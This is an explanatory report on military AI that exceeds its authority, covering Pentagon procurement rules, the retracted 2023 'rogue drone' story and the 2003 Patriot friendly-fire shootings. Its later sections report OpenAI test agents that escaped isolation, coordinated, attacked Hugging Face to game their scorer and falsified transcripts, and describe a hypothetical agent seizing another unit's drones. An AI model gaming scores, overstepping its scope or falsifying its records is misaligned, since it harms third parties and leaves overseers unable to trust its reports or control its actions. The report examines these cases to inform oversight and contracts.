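# Wartime bureaucracy and military AI that exceeds its authority

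## The joke about government-programmed machines and the question behind it

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to pick out targets, process surveillance, advise commanders and, in a few weapons, choose what to strike. The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) alone has more than 300 AI projects in development, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). States limit what such systems may do through purchase contracts, reviews by lawyers and policy officials, tests, and the chain of command, which passes orders down and responsibility up. Applying these limits takes time, which is scarce in a war.

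According to a common joke, a machine programmed by the government will answer to no one, least of all in wartime. "Answer to no one" can mean that the machine disobeys or that officials escape blame. The joke implies that governments build machines badly, that nobody is in charge of them, and that nobody is punished when they go wrong. These claims need not all be true together. For example, a well-made weapon may have nobody clearly in charge of it, and the official in charge of a bad one may lose their career over it.

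Governments mostly buy this software from contractors or adapt commercial models, and they write rather little of it themselves, so the claim about building rests on a false premise. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes a Pentagon instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 and directs the department's offices to consider software they already have, open-source code and commercial products before they develop or acquire anything new. NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 on AI in national security, tells agencies to adapt commercial and open-source systems where appropriate, according to CADE's *White House directs faster AI adoption across US national security agencies*. It also calls for contract clauses that prevent any company from disabling or materially modifying a system the government relies on, which would concern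 only a buyer (LexBlog's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) quotes the wording).

The military does some of this work in-house. Airmen designed an AI-powered shotgun as a last-ditch defence against drones, according to a video report listed alongside Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). The September instruction also lets the Pentagon's own developers use AI to write code, if they treat the output as unverified and remain accountable for it. So "programmed by the government" can mean a contractor's product, an adapted commercial model, or code that a model generated and a Pentagon team checked.

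A survey by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, is better evidence that the Pentagon's AI work is uneven than that it is bad. For a report of 14 October 2026, the GAO surveyed ten officials from ten of the Pentagon's AI projects. As KJZZ reported, four said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's tenets for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, but that counts for little against them, since careful teams look for risks. Ten projects out of 300 can't give a rate for the whole, some of the ten were at an early stage, and the tenets come from a 2021 memo, which is not binding in the way a rule is.

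On paper, the claim that nobody is in charge is almost the opposite of the truth. Pentagon policy requires three senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development, and three to approve them again before troops get them. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, NSPM-11 places accountability for AI use within the military chain of command, not with an outside regulator. One passage of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) makes commanders accountable "at every level of command," but only for privacy and civil liberties. The problem may be that the people in charge are too few or too hurried. The Pentagon division that helps teach the responsible-AI guidelines had authority to hire ten people in 2023 and had filled three of the posts by February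 2026.

Officials also dislike the bureaucracy. When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026, he complained that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it" (The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*). Three weeks later, officials setting out the new buying model promised not to "replace one bureaucracy with another" (MeriTalk, *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*). But much of the process that slows a weapon down also checks it.

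Whether anyone is punished depends on the law, on records, and on what it means for a machine to exceed its authority. In the most famous supposed example, no machine had exceeded its authority.

### The "rogue drone" of 2023

The Royal Aeronautical Society, a British professional body for aviation, held a summit on air and space combat in London on 23 and 24 May 2023. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke there, and Robinson and Bridgewater (2023) wrote up his talk for the society in *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*.

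In their account, trainers had set a drone to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites in simulation, with a human operator giving the final go or no-go. The drone earned points for destroying sites. It got none when the operator said no-go, so it killed the operator. The trainers then penalised it for killing the operator, and it instead destroyed the communication tower that let the operator call it off.

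The story reached the national press about a week after the summit. Channel 4 collected headlines from Vice News, Insider and Fox News. All three called the event a simulation or a simulated test, so none claimed that a real person had died. But Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) reproduced a social media post, shared hundreds of times, that told the story and mentioned a simulation only in an attached screenshot.

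An Air Force spokesperson, Ann Stefanek, denied that the service had run any such simulation and called Hamilton's remarks "anecdotal", a word quoted in the headline of Defense One's *USAF Calls Killer-AI Report 'Anecdotal'* (2023). On 2 June the society added a notice to its report, stating that Hamilton "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a hypothetical thought experiment from outside the military. Hamilton told the society that the Air Force had never run the experiment but did not need to in order to see that this was "a plausible outcome".

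The only source for the event had withdrawn the account, which is enough reason to exclude it from the evidence. This holds even though Full Fact and Channel 4 could not inspect every simulation the US military has run, and the Air Force had an interest in denying the event. Three national headlines had been based on one passage in a talk, with no paper, data or test report behind it.

The story was also doubtful on its own terms. If the drone needed a "go" before it could fire, killing the operator or destroying the tower would have gained it nothing, because it could no longer receive permission. The plot works only if the drone would fire unless the operator vetoed it. "Final go/no-go" could describe either arrangement, and nobody in the published versions explained which one they meant.

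The BBC's *US Air Force denies AI drone attacked operator in test* reports that specialists it spoke to before the correction were very sceptical, and one said the story seemed to lack "important context". Steve Wright, a professor of aerospace engineering at the University of the West of England, said aircraft designers deal with this kind of danger by adding a second computer, programmed in the old style, which can "pull the plug" when the first does something strange. Wright was describing good practice in aircraft control, which doesn't establish that every military drone has such a computer.

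In the same summit report, Air Commodore Blythe Crawford of the Royal Air Force called traditional procurement "incredibly slow" and said that a capability tends to enter service in an environment it was not designed for. His complaint bears more directly on the joke because it describes how a machine could go wrong without rebelling, though it too is one officer's opinion.

### Three layers of authority

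Authority is what a person or system has permission to do, and it has three layers. The widest is law, which includes the law of war, treaties and a state's own statutes, and determines what the state's forces may do at all. Within the law are orders passed down the chain of command, including rules of engagement, which specify when, where and against whom forces may use force. The last layer is the locks, settings and software built into the machine, which limit what it can physically do without someone's approval.

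Suppose a commander's order permits a drone to attack vehicles inside a marked stretch of valley from two o'clock to three. The law allows attacks on enemy military vehicles and forbids them on ambulances. The drone's permissions consist of a boundary on a digital map, a timer, and image-recognition software that distinguishes vehicles from everything else.

Now suppose a technician sets the timer to ninety minutes by mistake. A strike at twenty past three would then be within the machine's permissions but outside the order. Or suppose the timer is right, but at half past two the software mistakes an ambulance for a lorry. The drone attacks a vehicle at a time and place the order allowed, but the law protects that vehicle. If someone instead draws the boundary too tightly, the drone will not fire on a vehicle that the commander lawfully ordered it to attack, and the soldiers who counted on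 the strike may be harmed as a result.

Saying that a machine exceeded its authority therefore means little without specifying which layer it broke. In Hamilton's thought experiment, the orders were sound (the machine was not to strike after a no-go, and obviously not to strike the operator). The fault was that the machine's permissions were far wider than its orders.

### Kinds of system

The usual terms for military systems classify them by which decisions a person still makes. The American definitions come from the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), first issued in 2012. NSPM-11 ordered an update within 90 days, by early September 2026, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published one by late October, so this report uses the 2023 wording.

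Once activated, a semi-autonomous weapon system engages only targets that an operator has selected. It may also find and track possible targets, rank the ones the operator has chosen, time the shot, or home in on a target by itself after launch. The operator may select a single target or a "specific target group", such as one particular formation of tanks, but not a general class of targets, such as all tanks of a particular model.

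Once activated, an autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The drone in the valley is one, because "vehicles" is a general class and the software picks out individual vehicles. If a person watches the drone and can stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage, the drone is an operator-supervised weapon system, which is still autonomous under the directive. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives popular shorthand for the three terms: a human in the loop (semi-autonomous), on the loop (operator-supervised) or out of the loop (fully autonomous).

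These labels describe the role people keep for themselves more than the machine's capability. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, published in 2026, cites the American company Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone. Anduril has marketed them as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator must still approve each attack. That policy makes the drones semi-autonomous even though they could operate autonomously. By contrast, the Israeli Harpy, which seeks out and destroys enemy radars, arguably met the definition of an autonomous weapon in the early 1990s, long before the present wave of AI.

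This makes it hard for outside observers to tell what a weapon was doing. According to a 2021 United Nations report, the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone, was used in Libya against convoys and retreating fighters without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that it had acted autonomously, but the manufacturer, STM, disputes that.

The definitions themselves can also be unclear. In a hypothetical from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive doesn't clearly say whether the swarm may now hunt them one by one. An operator selected the formation, but nobody has selected these particular tanks since, and the swarm may find others that never belonged to it.

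Two other kinds of system, decision-support systems and AI agents, do not fire weapons themselves. A decision-support system recommends targets or actions to people. An unarmed version of the valley drone would supply data to one if it sent headquarters a ranked list of vehicles. An AI agent is a model that pursues a goal over many steps, using software tools, with little human input between steps. An agent told to stop a supply convoy might search the surveillance feeds, assign drones to look closer and draft a plan of attack for a commander. Scale AI promotes something similar as "agentic warfare". Directive 3000.09 does not cover cyber capabilities or systems that are not weapons, and it is unclear whether it would cover an agent that plans strikes and passes instructions to weapons.

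The directive calls the outcome these rules are meant to prevent an "unintended engagement". This is the use of force against people or objects that commanders and operators did not mean to attack, including damage to bystanders beyond what the law, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. It overlaps with exceeding authority but is not the same. The strike on the ambulance is an unintended engagement even though the drone stayed within every limit in its software. The late strike, at twenty past three, exceeds the order even if it destroys the kind of enemy lorry the commander wanted destroyed. The Pentagon's stated aim is to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still completing the mission, rather than to eliminate them, since any weapon that fires might hit the wrong thing.

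### From requirement to inquiry

A military system passes through seven stages, and people can set, check or lose sight of its limits at each one.

1. Requirement: a military service or command writes down what it needs the system to do.
2. Contract: the government and a supplier agree on what the supplier will deliver and on who may use, inspect or change it.
3. Review: lawyers examine whether forces can use a new weapon lawfully, and for some autonomous weapons senior officials decide whether the project may go ahead.
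4. Test: the developer, and then ordinary users under realistic conditions, find out how the system behaves.
5. Fielding: the service puts the system into operational use, as distinct from trials and exercises.
6. Use: commanders issue orders for a mission, and operators activate the system within them.
7. Inquiry: after an accident, investigators work out what happened, what each person had authorised and who must answer for it.

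Real projects repeat some steps on this list. Directive 3000.09 requires senior review before formal development and again before fielding, and a substantial change to a weapon's algorithms, targets or intended operating environment can require repeating both reviews.

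## How a military system comes to exceed its authority

A military system can exceed its authority in at least four ways. It may misidentify a target, or carry out an instruction in a way its commander did not intend. People may use it for a task or in a place that nobody approved. An AI agent may also go beyond its assignment because doing so helps it reach its goal. A single accident often involves several of these, and some can happen without any fault in the machine.

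### Four routes

A weapon system can misidentify a target by giving it the wrong label. A sensor records speed, heat, shape or a radio reply, and software compares the record with stored descriptions or with patterns it learned from examples, then assigns a label such as "lorry". The weapon's rules apply to the label, so if they permit attacks on lorries, the weapon may fire. An operator who must approve the shot often sees the same label as a symbol on a screen. The drone in the valley mislabelled an ambulance as a lorry, and every step after that was correct.

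An instruction can also cause trouble, even if the machine has identified everything correctly. A command's effect depends on the machine's settings, which the commander may have forgotten or never known. Suppose the drone has broken off an attack and its commander orders it to "resume", meaning go back to patrolling. If the software treats "resume" as "carry on with the last task", the drone will finish the attack.

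Unapproved use begins long after the engineers have finished their work. They tested the weapon for a certain place, enemy and job, and officials approved it based on those tests. Then a unit finds the weapon useful for something else, or the war moves. A commander might take a drone approved for attacking vehicles in a valley and send it to a town, where nearly every vehicle belongs to a civilian. The software works as well as before, but the vehicles it can target now include buses.

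*Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents, describes how a Patriot, an American missile-defence system, failed in 1991 after operators ran it for longer than expected. The longer its computer ran without a restart, the less precisely it tracked incoming missiles. Specialists knew this and had written a correction, but it got low priority because they doubted that operators would run the computer for so long. The operators did, and an Iraqi Scud missile hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia, killing 28 soldiers. The Patriot did too little in this case, but a similar gap between expected and actual use can also make a system do more than it should.

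An AI agent can exceed its authority even when its orders are clear. Its assignment covers certain systems and actions, called its scope. When the permitted steps fail, the agent tries others, and its tools may allow a step that its orders rule out. For example, an agent might be ordered to stop a supply convoy using its own unit's drones. If those drones can't find the convoy, and the agent's password also works on a neighbouring brigade's drones, the agent may redirect the brigade's drones. It has no authority over them, and the brigade may need them where they are.

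The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 sorts the causes differently. It defines a "failure" as a loss of intended function or a system's inability to perform as intended or designed. The causes it lists are human error, faulty interaction between people and machines, malfunctions, poor communications, coding errors, enemy action (cyber-attacks, tampering with suppliers, jamming, false signals and decoys) and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. The list is not exhaustive. The wording of the first directive, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, shows that the list has barely changed since 2012.

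Misidentification fits this list, since a decoy, a coding error or an unanticipated situation can cause it. A misunderstood instruction counts as human error or faulty interaction. Unapproved use fits less well, because the machine may be doing exactly what its designers intended. The directive addresses it separately by requiring commanders of US operations to use these weapons in line with their design, testing, training and approval.

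The directive's account of failure is least suited to an agent that leaves its scope. This can happen without a malfunction, enemy action or a coding error, and saying that the agent failed to perform "as intended" only describes the result. The directive also requires tests to include "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior", which means behaviour that nobody designed and that appears when a system's parts work together. That requirement is more relevant, but the directive excludes cyber capabilities, and therefore any agent that breaks into computers.

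### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed these incidents. Patriot's job was to stop Iraqi ballistic missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft, but a battery could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. In a third incident, a US pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it, but nobody died.

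Hawley (2017), who worked on Patriot as an Army psychologist for more than 35 years, describes its two operating modes in *Patriot Wars*. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot does not fire until an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, which would make it an operator-supervised weapon system in today's terms.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait early on 23 March, local time. As it began its descent, a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, lists the computer's classification criteria among the problems. They were very broad because they drew on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have, and a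 descending Tornado met them.

The battery then sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, an electronic challenge that friendly aircraft answer with a code, but it received no reply. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure, and that its crew didn't know. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it.

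The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached their headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and had little information about the wider airspace. The Army had trained them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. It had drilled them on generic threats and neglected the specific threats from Iraq and how to spot false alarms. They fired at the Tornado, killing both men aboard. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

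By this account people launched the missile, so the Tornado shootdown is a poor example of a machine firing by itself. The crew had also followed the rules of engagement. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American investigation reached this conclusion too. The British inquiry faulted the rules, which were not robust enough to stop a crew from shooting at a mislabelled friendly aircraft.

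The software had not broken down either, and it applied the criteria its programmers had given it. McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, a thesis about this accident, follows the safety engineer Nancy Leveson in arguing that complex systems can fail through unsafe interactions between parts that each work. The Tornado's IFF set did fail, but that radio fault alone should not have been enough to get the aircraft shot down. It also took the broad criteria, the missing code, the weak communications and the training.

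Commanders responded by adding a safeguard. According to Hawley, batteries stayed in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. On 2 April, two US Navy F/A-18s were near Karbala, in central Iraq, returning to their aircraft carrier, when a Patriot system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes this to electromagnetic interference, and *Machine Failing* adds that Patriot radars could generate such "ghost tracks" when they were close together and following the same aircraft.

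The officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready. According to Hawley, the officer only wanted to prepare, and either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The false missile was still on the system, so the first available launcher fired. Because of a precaution against hasty firing, the order to get ready had worked as an order to fire. The interceptor searched for a ballistic missile with its own seeker, found an F/A-18 instead, and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

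The official account differs. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports a summary from US Central Command, which ran the war. One battery mistook the aircraft for a missile and told a command centre, which made the same mistake. A second battery, nearer the front, also detected the aircraft and concluded it was a missile heading for the battery. Each report made the others more believable, and the centre then ordered the launch of two missiles.

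Central Command's account describes a misidentification followed by an intentional order to launch, while Hawley's describes a misidentification followed by a misunderstood instruction. Both may refer to the same words, since an order to ready the launchers had the effect of an order to launch, and a short summary could easily record it that way. Hawley's version explains how the shot came about, which the summary, as the Post reported it, left unclear. But he published it 14 years later, as a critic who had warned the Army about the automatic mode. The accounts also differ on the aftermath. Hawley says an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer, while Central Command's spokeswoman said that no disciplinary action was warranted.

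These errors were rare relative to the number of chances to make them, but common relative to the number of times the Patriots fired. The Defense Science Board counted some 41,000 coalition flights and about 60 Patriot fire units, so the units had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft. If every unit had seen every flight once, that would make about 2.5 million observations, and an error rate of one in a million would still have produced two or three wrong labels. The batteries fired on only nine real ballistic missiles, so two of their 11 engagements, or 18 per cent, were against friendly aircraft.

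Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic, and the operators had learned to trust the software. That would have suited a heavy missile attack, but the trust was misplaced in this war because almost everything in the sky belonged to the coalition. By the board's figures, there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile that Patriot engaged. IFF had already performed poorly in many training exercises, and the board was "puzzled" that nobody had properly fixed it. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army admitted that after 12 years of training mainly against ballistic missiles, some of the officers' skills in keeping track of the wider situation had deteriorated.

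Hawley writes that the firing logic for Patriot's automatic mode was adapted from Safeguard, a short-lived American system for shooting at nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where almost nothing else would be flying. Patriot worked lower down, among ordinary aircraft. When the Army first fielded it in 1984, official guidance was not to use the automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, ballistic missiles left too little time for people to manage each shot, so crews switched to automatic. They shot down no aircraft, despite anecdotal reports of close calls, and the Army came away confident.

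Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 urging caution, but by his own account it had no effect. His account may be biased, since it shows him to have been right, but the board reached much the same view of the automatic procedure without relying on it. By 2003, a use that official guidance had once ruled out had become the Army's normal practice, so the crews were not secretly using a forbidden mode.

### Commercial agents in 2026

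Unlike Patriot's software, which followed fixed rules, the agents that militaries can now buy choose their own steps. The recent evidence about these agents comes from their developers and from outside testers.

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, another AI company, without being told to. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skill by having each one break into a particular piece of software and bring back data as proof. The fullest independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and organised joint projects. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

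The trouble began when many of the agents were given impossible tasks by mistake and looked for ways to get a passing score anyway. METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked. They had not misread their instructions, since they wrote in their own reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and still joined in.

Like Colonel Hamilton's imaginary drone, the agents went after points, but here METR had some 1,300 transcripts to examine. Its inquiry was still limited. Three people spent six days at OpenAI's premises and left much of the reading to AI agents that they themselves call "often-unreliable". OpenAI could also remove confidential material, although METR marked the important removals. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI published its own findings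 on the same day as METR. METR had not seen or checked those findings. Seven hundred attackers is an alarming number, but it is a small share of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched.

Among the roughly 1,200 agents that had made contact with one another, the share was about 58 per cent. That figure does not apply to agents in general, because many of these had received impossible tasks and were already looking for a way round them. The agents also organised one another. One sent out hundreds of assignments, and some others ran experiments for the group at the risk of failing their own tasks. Testing one agent at a time would not have revealed this coordination.

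Some agents also tried to falsify the transcripts of their own work because they wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had reached their answers. METR found small falsifications in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. These are probably too minor to undermine its account of the attack, but anyone using an agent's own record to investigate a military accident would have to allow for the possibility that the agent had falsified parts of it.

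### From test agents to military ones

The percentages can't be carried over to an armed force, because they describe a few models in one test, and a different task, model or set of tools would give different numbers. The Hugging Face case also comes from a test of hacking, where the agent is assigned to attack a computer and errs only in choosing which one, whereas an agent that schedules fuel deliveries has a job that doesn't involve attacking computers.

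Permissions may differ as well. A military can keep an agent on a closed network, give it no path to a weapon, and require a person to carry out whatever it proposes. The agent could still write a bad plan, but it couldn't launch anything. The case of the Hugging Face agents shows the risk of relying on such barriers without checking them, since OpenAI thought it had isolated those agents too, but it doesn't show that every barrier would fail.

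A military version of a commercial model might also have fewer safeguards. An armed force that bought a model for hacking would want it without some of the filters that stop it from helping with cyber-attacks. The force could add its own controls, but a test at OpenAI doesn't show how well those would work.

The sequence of events is the part of the evidence that carries over best to military systems. An agent had a goal it could not reach by permitted means, had tools that allowed more than its orders did, and kept looking for a way. None of this depends on a benchmark. Military tasks are often impossible too, because the convoy has already left or the intelligence was wrong, and an agent that gets credit for results will face the same choice between reporting failure and trying something else. The Hugging Face case also suggests that a clear written limit is not enough, since the agents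 had registered the limit and went past it.

It is hard for outsiders to judge whether an armed force has already had an incident like this. The 2003 shootings are documented military cases, but they didn't involve an AI agent. Hamilton's drone story would have been a clear example, but he withdrew it. A real case might also take a long time to become public. Central Command took more than 20 months to release its findings on the F/A-18, and the Defense Science Board's full report on Patriot is classified. A lack of public reports would therefore be weak evidence that military agents have behaved well. The Hugging Face case doesn't prove that a military agent has misbehaved, either.

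### Machines that overstep and institutions that over-delegate

Unlike the agents at OpenAI, Patriot did not go beyond its assignment in any comparable way. Its software applied the criteria it had, and its launchers fired according to their settings and the crews' actions. SpaceNews, summarising the Defense Science Board's findings, reported that the systems had been given "too much autonomy". That is a criticism of whoever decided that broad criteria, a largely automatic procedure and a minute's thought were enough to justify firing a missile.

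The two faults need different fixes. If a machine oversteps, its owner can tighten its permissions, correct it or switch it off. Making the machine more obedient does not help when an institution has handed over too much authority. With the same criteria, rules and minute to decide, a perfectly obedient Patriot would have called the Tornado a missile again. Both faults can also occur together. OpenAI had not authorised the attack on Hugging Face but had left it technically possible.

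To remedy over-delegation, the board recommended more operator involvement, along with the new software, displays and training that this would need. *Machine Failing* questions whether better operators alone could have done much, because they had so little time and information with which to overrule the system. It traces the problem to a development process, years earlier, that consulted soldiers only once the design was too costly to change. The paper cites the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who observed that operational testing had already revealed the risk of mistaking aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. Nobody corrected the fault or taught crews about it.

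Delegating is not always wrong. Hawley, despite his criticism, accepts that a large salvo of ballistic missiles could overwhelm people who tried to manage every shot. After the F/A-18 was lost, the US Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers specifically approved the shot. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for that, so in Hawley's view the order effectively removed Patriot from combat. The batteries launched nothing more in that campaign, and luckily there were no more ballistic missiles to shoot at.

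## What procurement contracts fix and who controls a bought system

Institutions that give a machine too much authority often do so first in the purchasing paperwork. Before a commander gives the system an order, a contract has already settled much of what it can do, what records it keeps and who may alter it. The soldiers who use the system may never have seen that contract.

### From a need to a specification

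A purchase begins when a military service or command describes something it needs, such as a way to stop enemy supply lorries at night. When several services share a problem, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer, decides its priority. For software, the Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction in force since 8 September, requires the chairman to favour "outcome-based, flexible requirements" and delegate as much of their approval as possible.

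The office running the purchase then writes a specification, which lists what the supplier must deliver. It also writes acceptance criteria, the results the system must show before the government takes delivery. The instruction calls for measurable and testable requirements.

Flexible requirements suit software, because users often learn what they want only by trying an early version. They suit limits on force much less well. Suppose the contract for the drone in the valley contained this clause:

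> The system shall engage enemy vehicles in its assigned area with appropriate operator involvement.

The supplier could satisfy the clause with a semi-autonomous drone, one that attacks unless the operator objects, or one that the operator switches on and leaves alone. The clause doesn't specify who assigns the area, whether anyone may redraw it during a flight, or what the drone does if it loses its radio link.

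When a contract uses a word like "appropriate", an engineer at the supplier has to turn it into a specific rule that software can follow. The rule may be sensible, but the engineer is outside the chain of command and has no authority to decide when a weapon fires. The acceptance criteria can also encourage a bad choice. If a drone must hit nine of ten test vehicles within five minutes, a version that doesn't wait for human approval will probably score best.

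A better clause would let the drone release a weapon only if an operator had approved that particular vehicle in the last 60 seconds, and would make it hold fire if the link dropped. A tester can check this by cutting the link and starting a stopwatch. However, an enemy could then stop the drone from firing by jamming its radio. A service might reject the clause for that reason, but then an official would have made the decision. The clause still wouldn't save the ambulance if the operator saw only the label "lorry" on the screen.

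The mismatched requirements in the GAO's survey suggest that the problem is real, but there is no evidence that the mismatches involved limits on force.

### What else a contract can settle

A contract can restrict a system's uses, for example by allowing it to plan supply runs but not to choose targets. The restriction binds the government and the supplier, but it won't stop a sergeant who has never read the contract unless a commander repeats it in an order or an engineer builds it into the system. Users can also accept restrictions without noticing, because much commercial software comes with licence terms that they accept by clicking a button. The September instruction directs offices to follow guidance that bans such terms unless someone has approved them.

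After an accident, investigators will want to know what label the software gave the target, which version was running, what the operator saw and what they pressed. The contract has to require these records, because storage costs money and a supplier has little reason to volunteer evidence against itself. The instruction gives the government rights to data on a supplier's development progress and recommends that software subscriptions include incident reporting and continuous monitoring, but neither provision guarantees a record of a particular shot. For an AI agent, the contract should also require the log to be stored where the agent can't edit it, given the falsified transcripts METR found at OpenAI.

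Contracts need a separate clause on updates, because commercial suppliers revise their models often and a revised model may behave differently from the one the military tested. The clause can require government approval before each new version replaces the last, and require the supplier to keep the old version ready. The instruction lists rollback, or returning to an earlier state, among the minimum requirements for resilient software.

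Testers also need access to more than the finished product. If that is all the contract gives them, they can see what the system does in their own trials but not what the supplier's trials found. The office buying the system can ask for those results, for permission to attack the system as an enemy would, and for a copy without the usual safety filters, but it has more leverage before it signs.

Data rights determine whether anyone except the supplier can repair the system. The Defense Innovation Board (2018), a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, recommended that every contract for purpose-built software require the supplier to provide the source code. The 2026 instruction makes "unlimited rights" the default for sharing code within the department and requires the department to obtain enough rights to maintain and modify what it buys. Source code helps less with a modern AI model,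 whose behaviour depends mostly on its weights, the numbers it learned in training. A programmer could read all the code around those weights and still not know why the model mistakes an ambulance for a lorry.

### Slower and faster ways to buy

The traditional route, under the Department of Defense's *Major Capability Acquisition* (2020), takes a large programme through a series of formal decisions. A senior official must agree before the programme moves from design to development and from development to production, and the biggest programmes must complete independent operational testing before full production. Air Commodore Crawford complained about this sort of process, but it gives officials several occasions to ask what the system is allowed to do, and a fixed specification to check it against. It can also keep a bad decision about this in place for decades.

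The software pathway, set out in the Department of Defense's *Operation of the Software Acquisition Pathway* (2020), replaces the long sequence with frequent small releases. The September instruction makes it the preferred route for all software acquisition programmes. Users sign agreements to stay involved throughout, and programmes periodically assess whether the software is worth having. Developers' tests and operational tests both remain, but the instruction describes them as continuous, "not final gates". Frequent releases let a team correct a dangerous setting in days rather than years. They also remove the single point at which a tester could reject the whole system, and each small change may look too minor to stop.

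Other transaction agreements and commercial solutions openings are ways of finding a supplier and making a deal, and the instruction makes them the default for the software pathway. An other transaction agreement is exempt from most of the usual federal purchasing rules. The parties negotiate many terms that an ordinary contract would include automatically, so a careful office can write tighter limits than any standard clause, but it can also forget to ask for audit rights if it is rushed. ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, notes that the instruction still requires sufficient intellectual property and data rights.

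In a commercial solutions opening, the government publishes a problem and companies propose solutions. Companies still compete, and experts still evaluate the proposals. But the supplier in effect writes the first draft of the requirement, including how much the system does without human approval. An office that wants an operator to approve every shot should say so in the problem it publishes.

None of these routes exempts a weapon from legal review or from the senior approvals in Directive 3000.09. But the instruction does not cover software that developers write with research or prototype money until that software moves into acquisition or operational use. Prototypes are one of the main things the Pentagon buys through other transaction agreements. If a unit takes a prototype drone to war, the instruction starts to apply on the day the drone flies, after engineers have written the code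 under whatever rules their office chose.

### Code that an AI wrote

The instruction requires the Pentagon's offices to treat AI-generated code as unverified and keep developers accountable for it. A person must review and approve any AI-generated change to a function that is critical for security or safety. All AI-generated code must also go through the same or similar review and security testing as code that people write, with reviewers looking for logical errors and safety implications as well as security holes. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, observes that the document suggests personnel could be held responsible if things go badly.

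Teams must also record which models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software. These records would help an investigator who suspected that one coding model had put the same mistake into several weapons.

The rule that a person must approve changes covers only the functions a team classes as safety-critical. The drone's trigger is plainly one of these. Its clock may not seem to be, but in the valley it determines when permission to attack runs out. If an AI rewrites the clock's code and confuses local time with Greenwich time, the drone could attack hours late. The general review might catch the mistake, but the approval rule applies only if someone has recognised what the clock does. The standby setting on the Patriot launchers caused trouble in a similar way.

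A tired reviewer can also approve code without understanding it, especially when an AI writes it faster than people can read. The instruction can't prevent that, but it names the people who must answer for the code, which the vague clause about operator involvement didn't. The instruction also lets offices apply for exceptions.

For AI in a finished product, offices must set performance benchmarks, check before deployment that the system meets them, and keep monitoring it in operation. These are good requirements, but they address performance, and a system can perform well at a task nobody authorised.

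### The dispute over "any lawful use"

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. Talks over putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform, broke down that September. According to Anthropic's court filing, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the Pentagon insisted on "all lawful uses", and Anthropic agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

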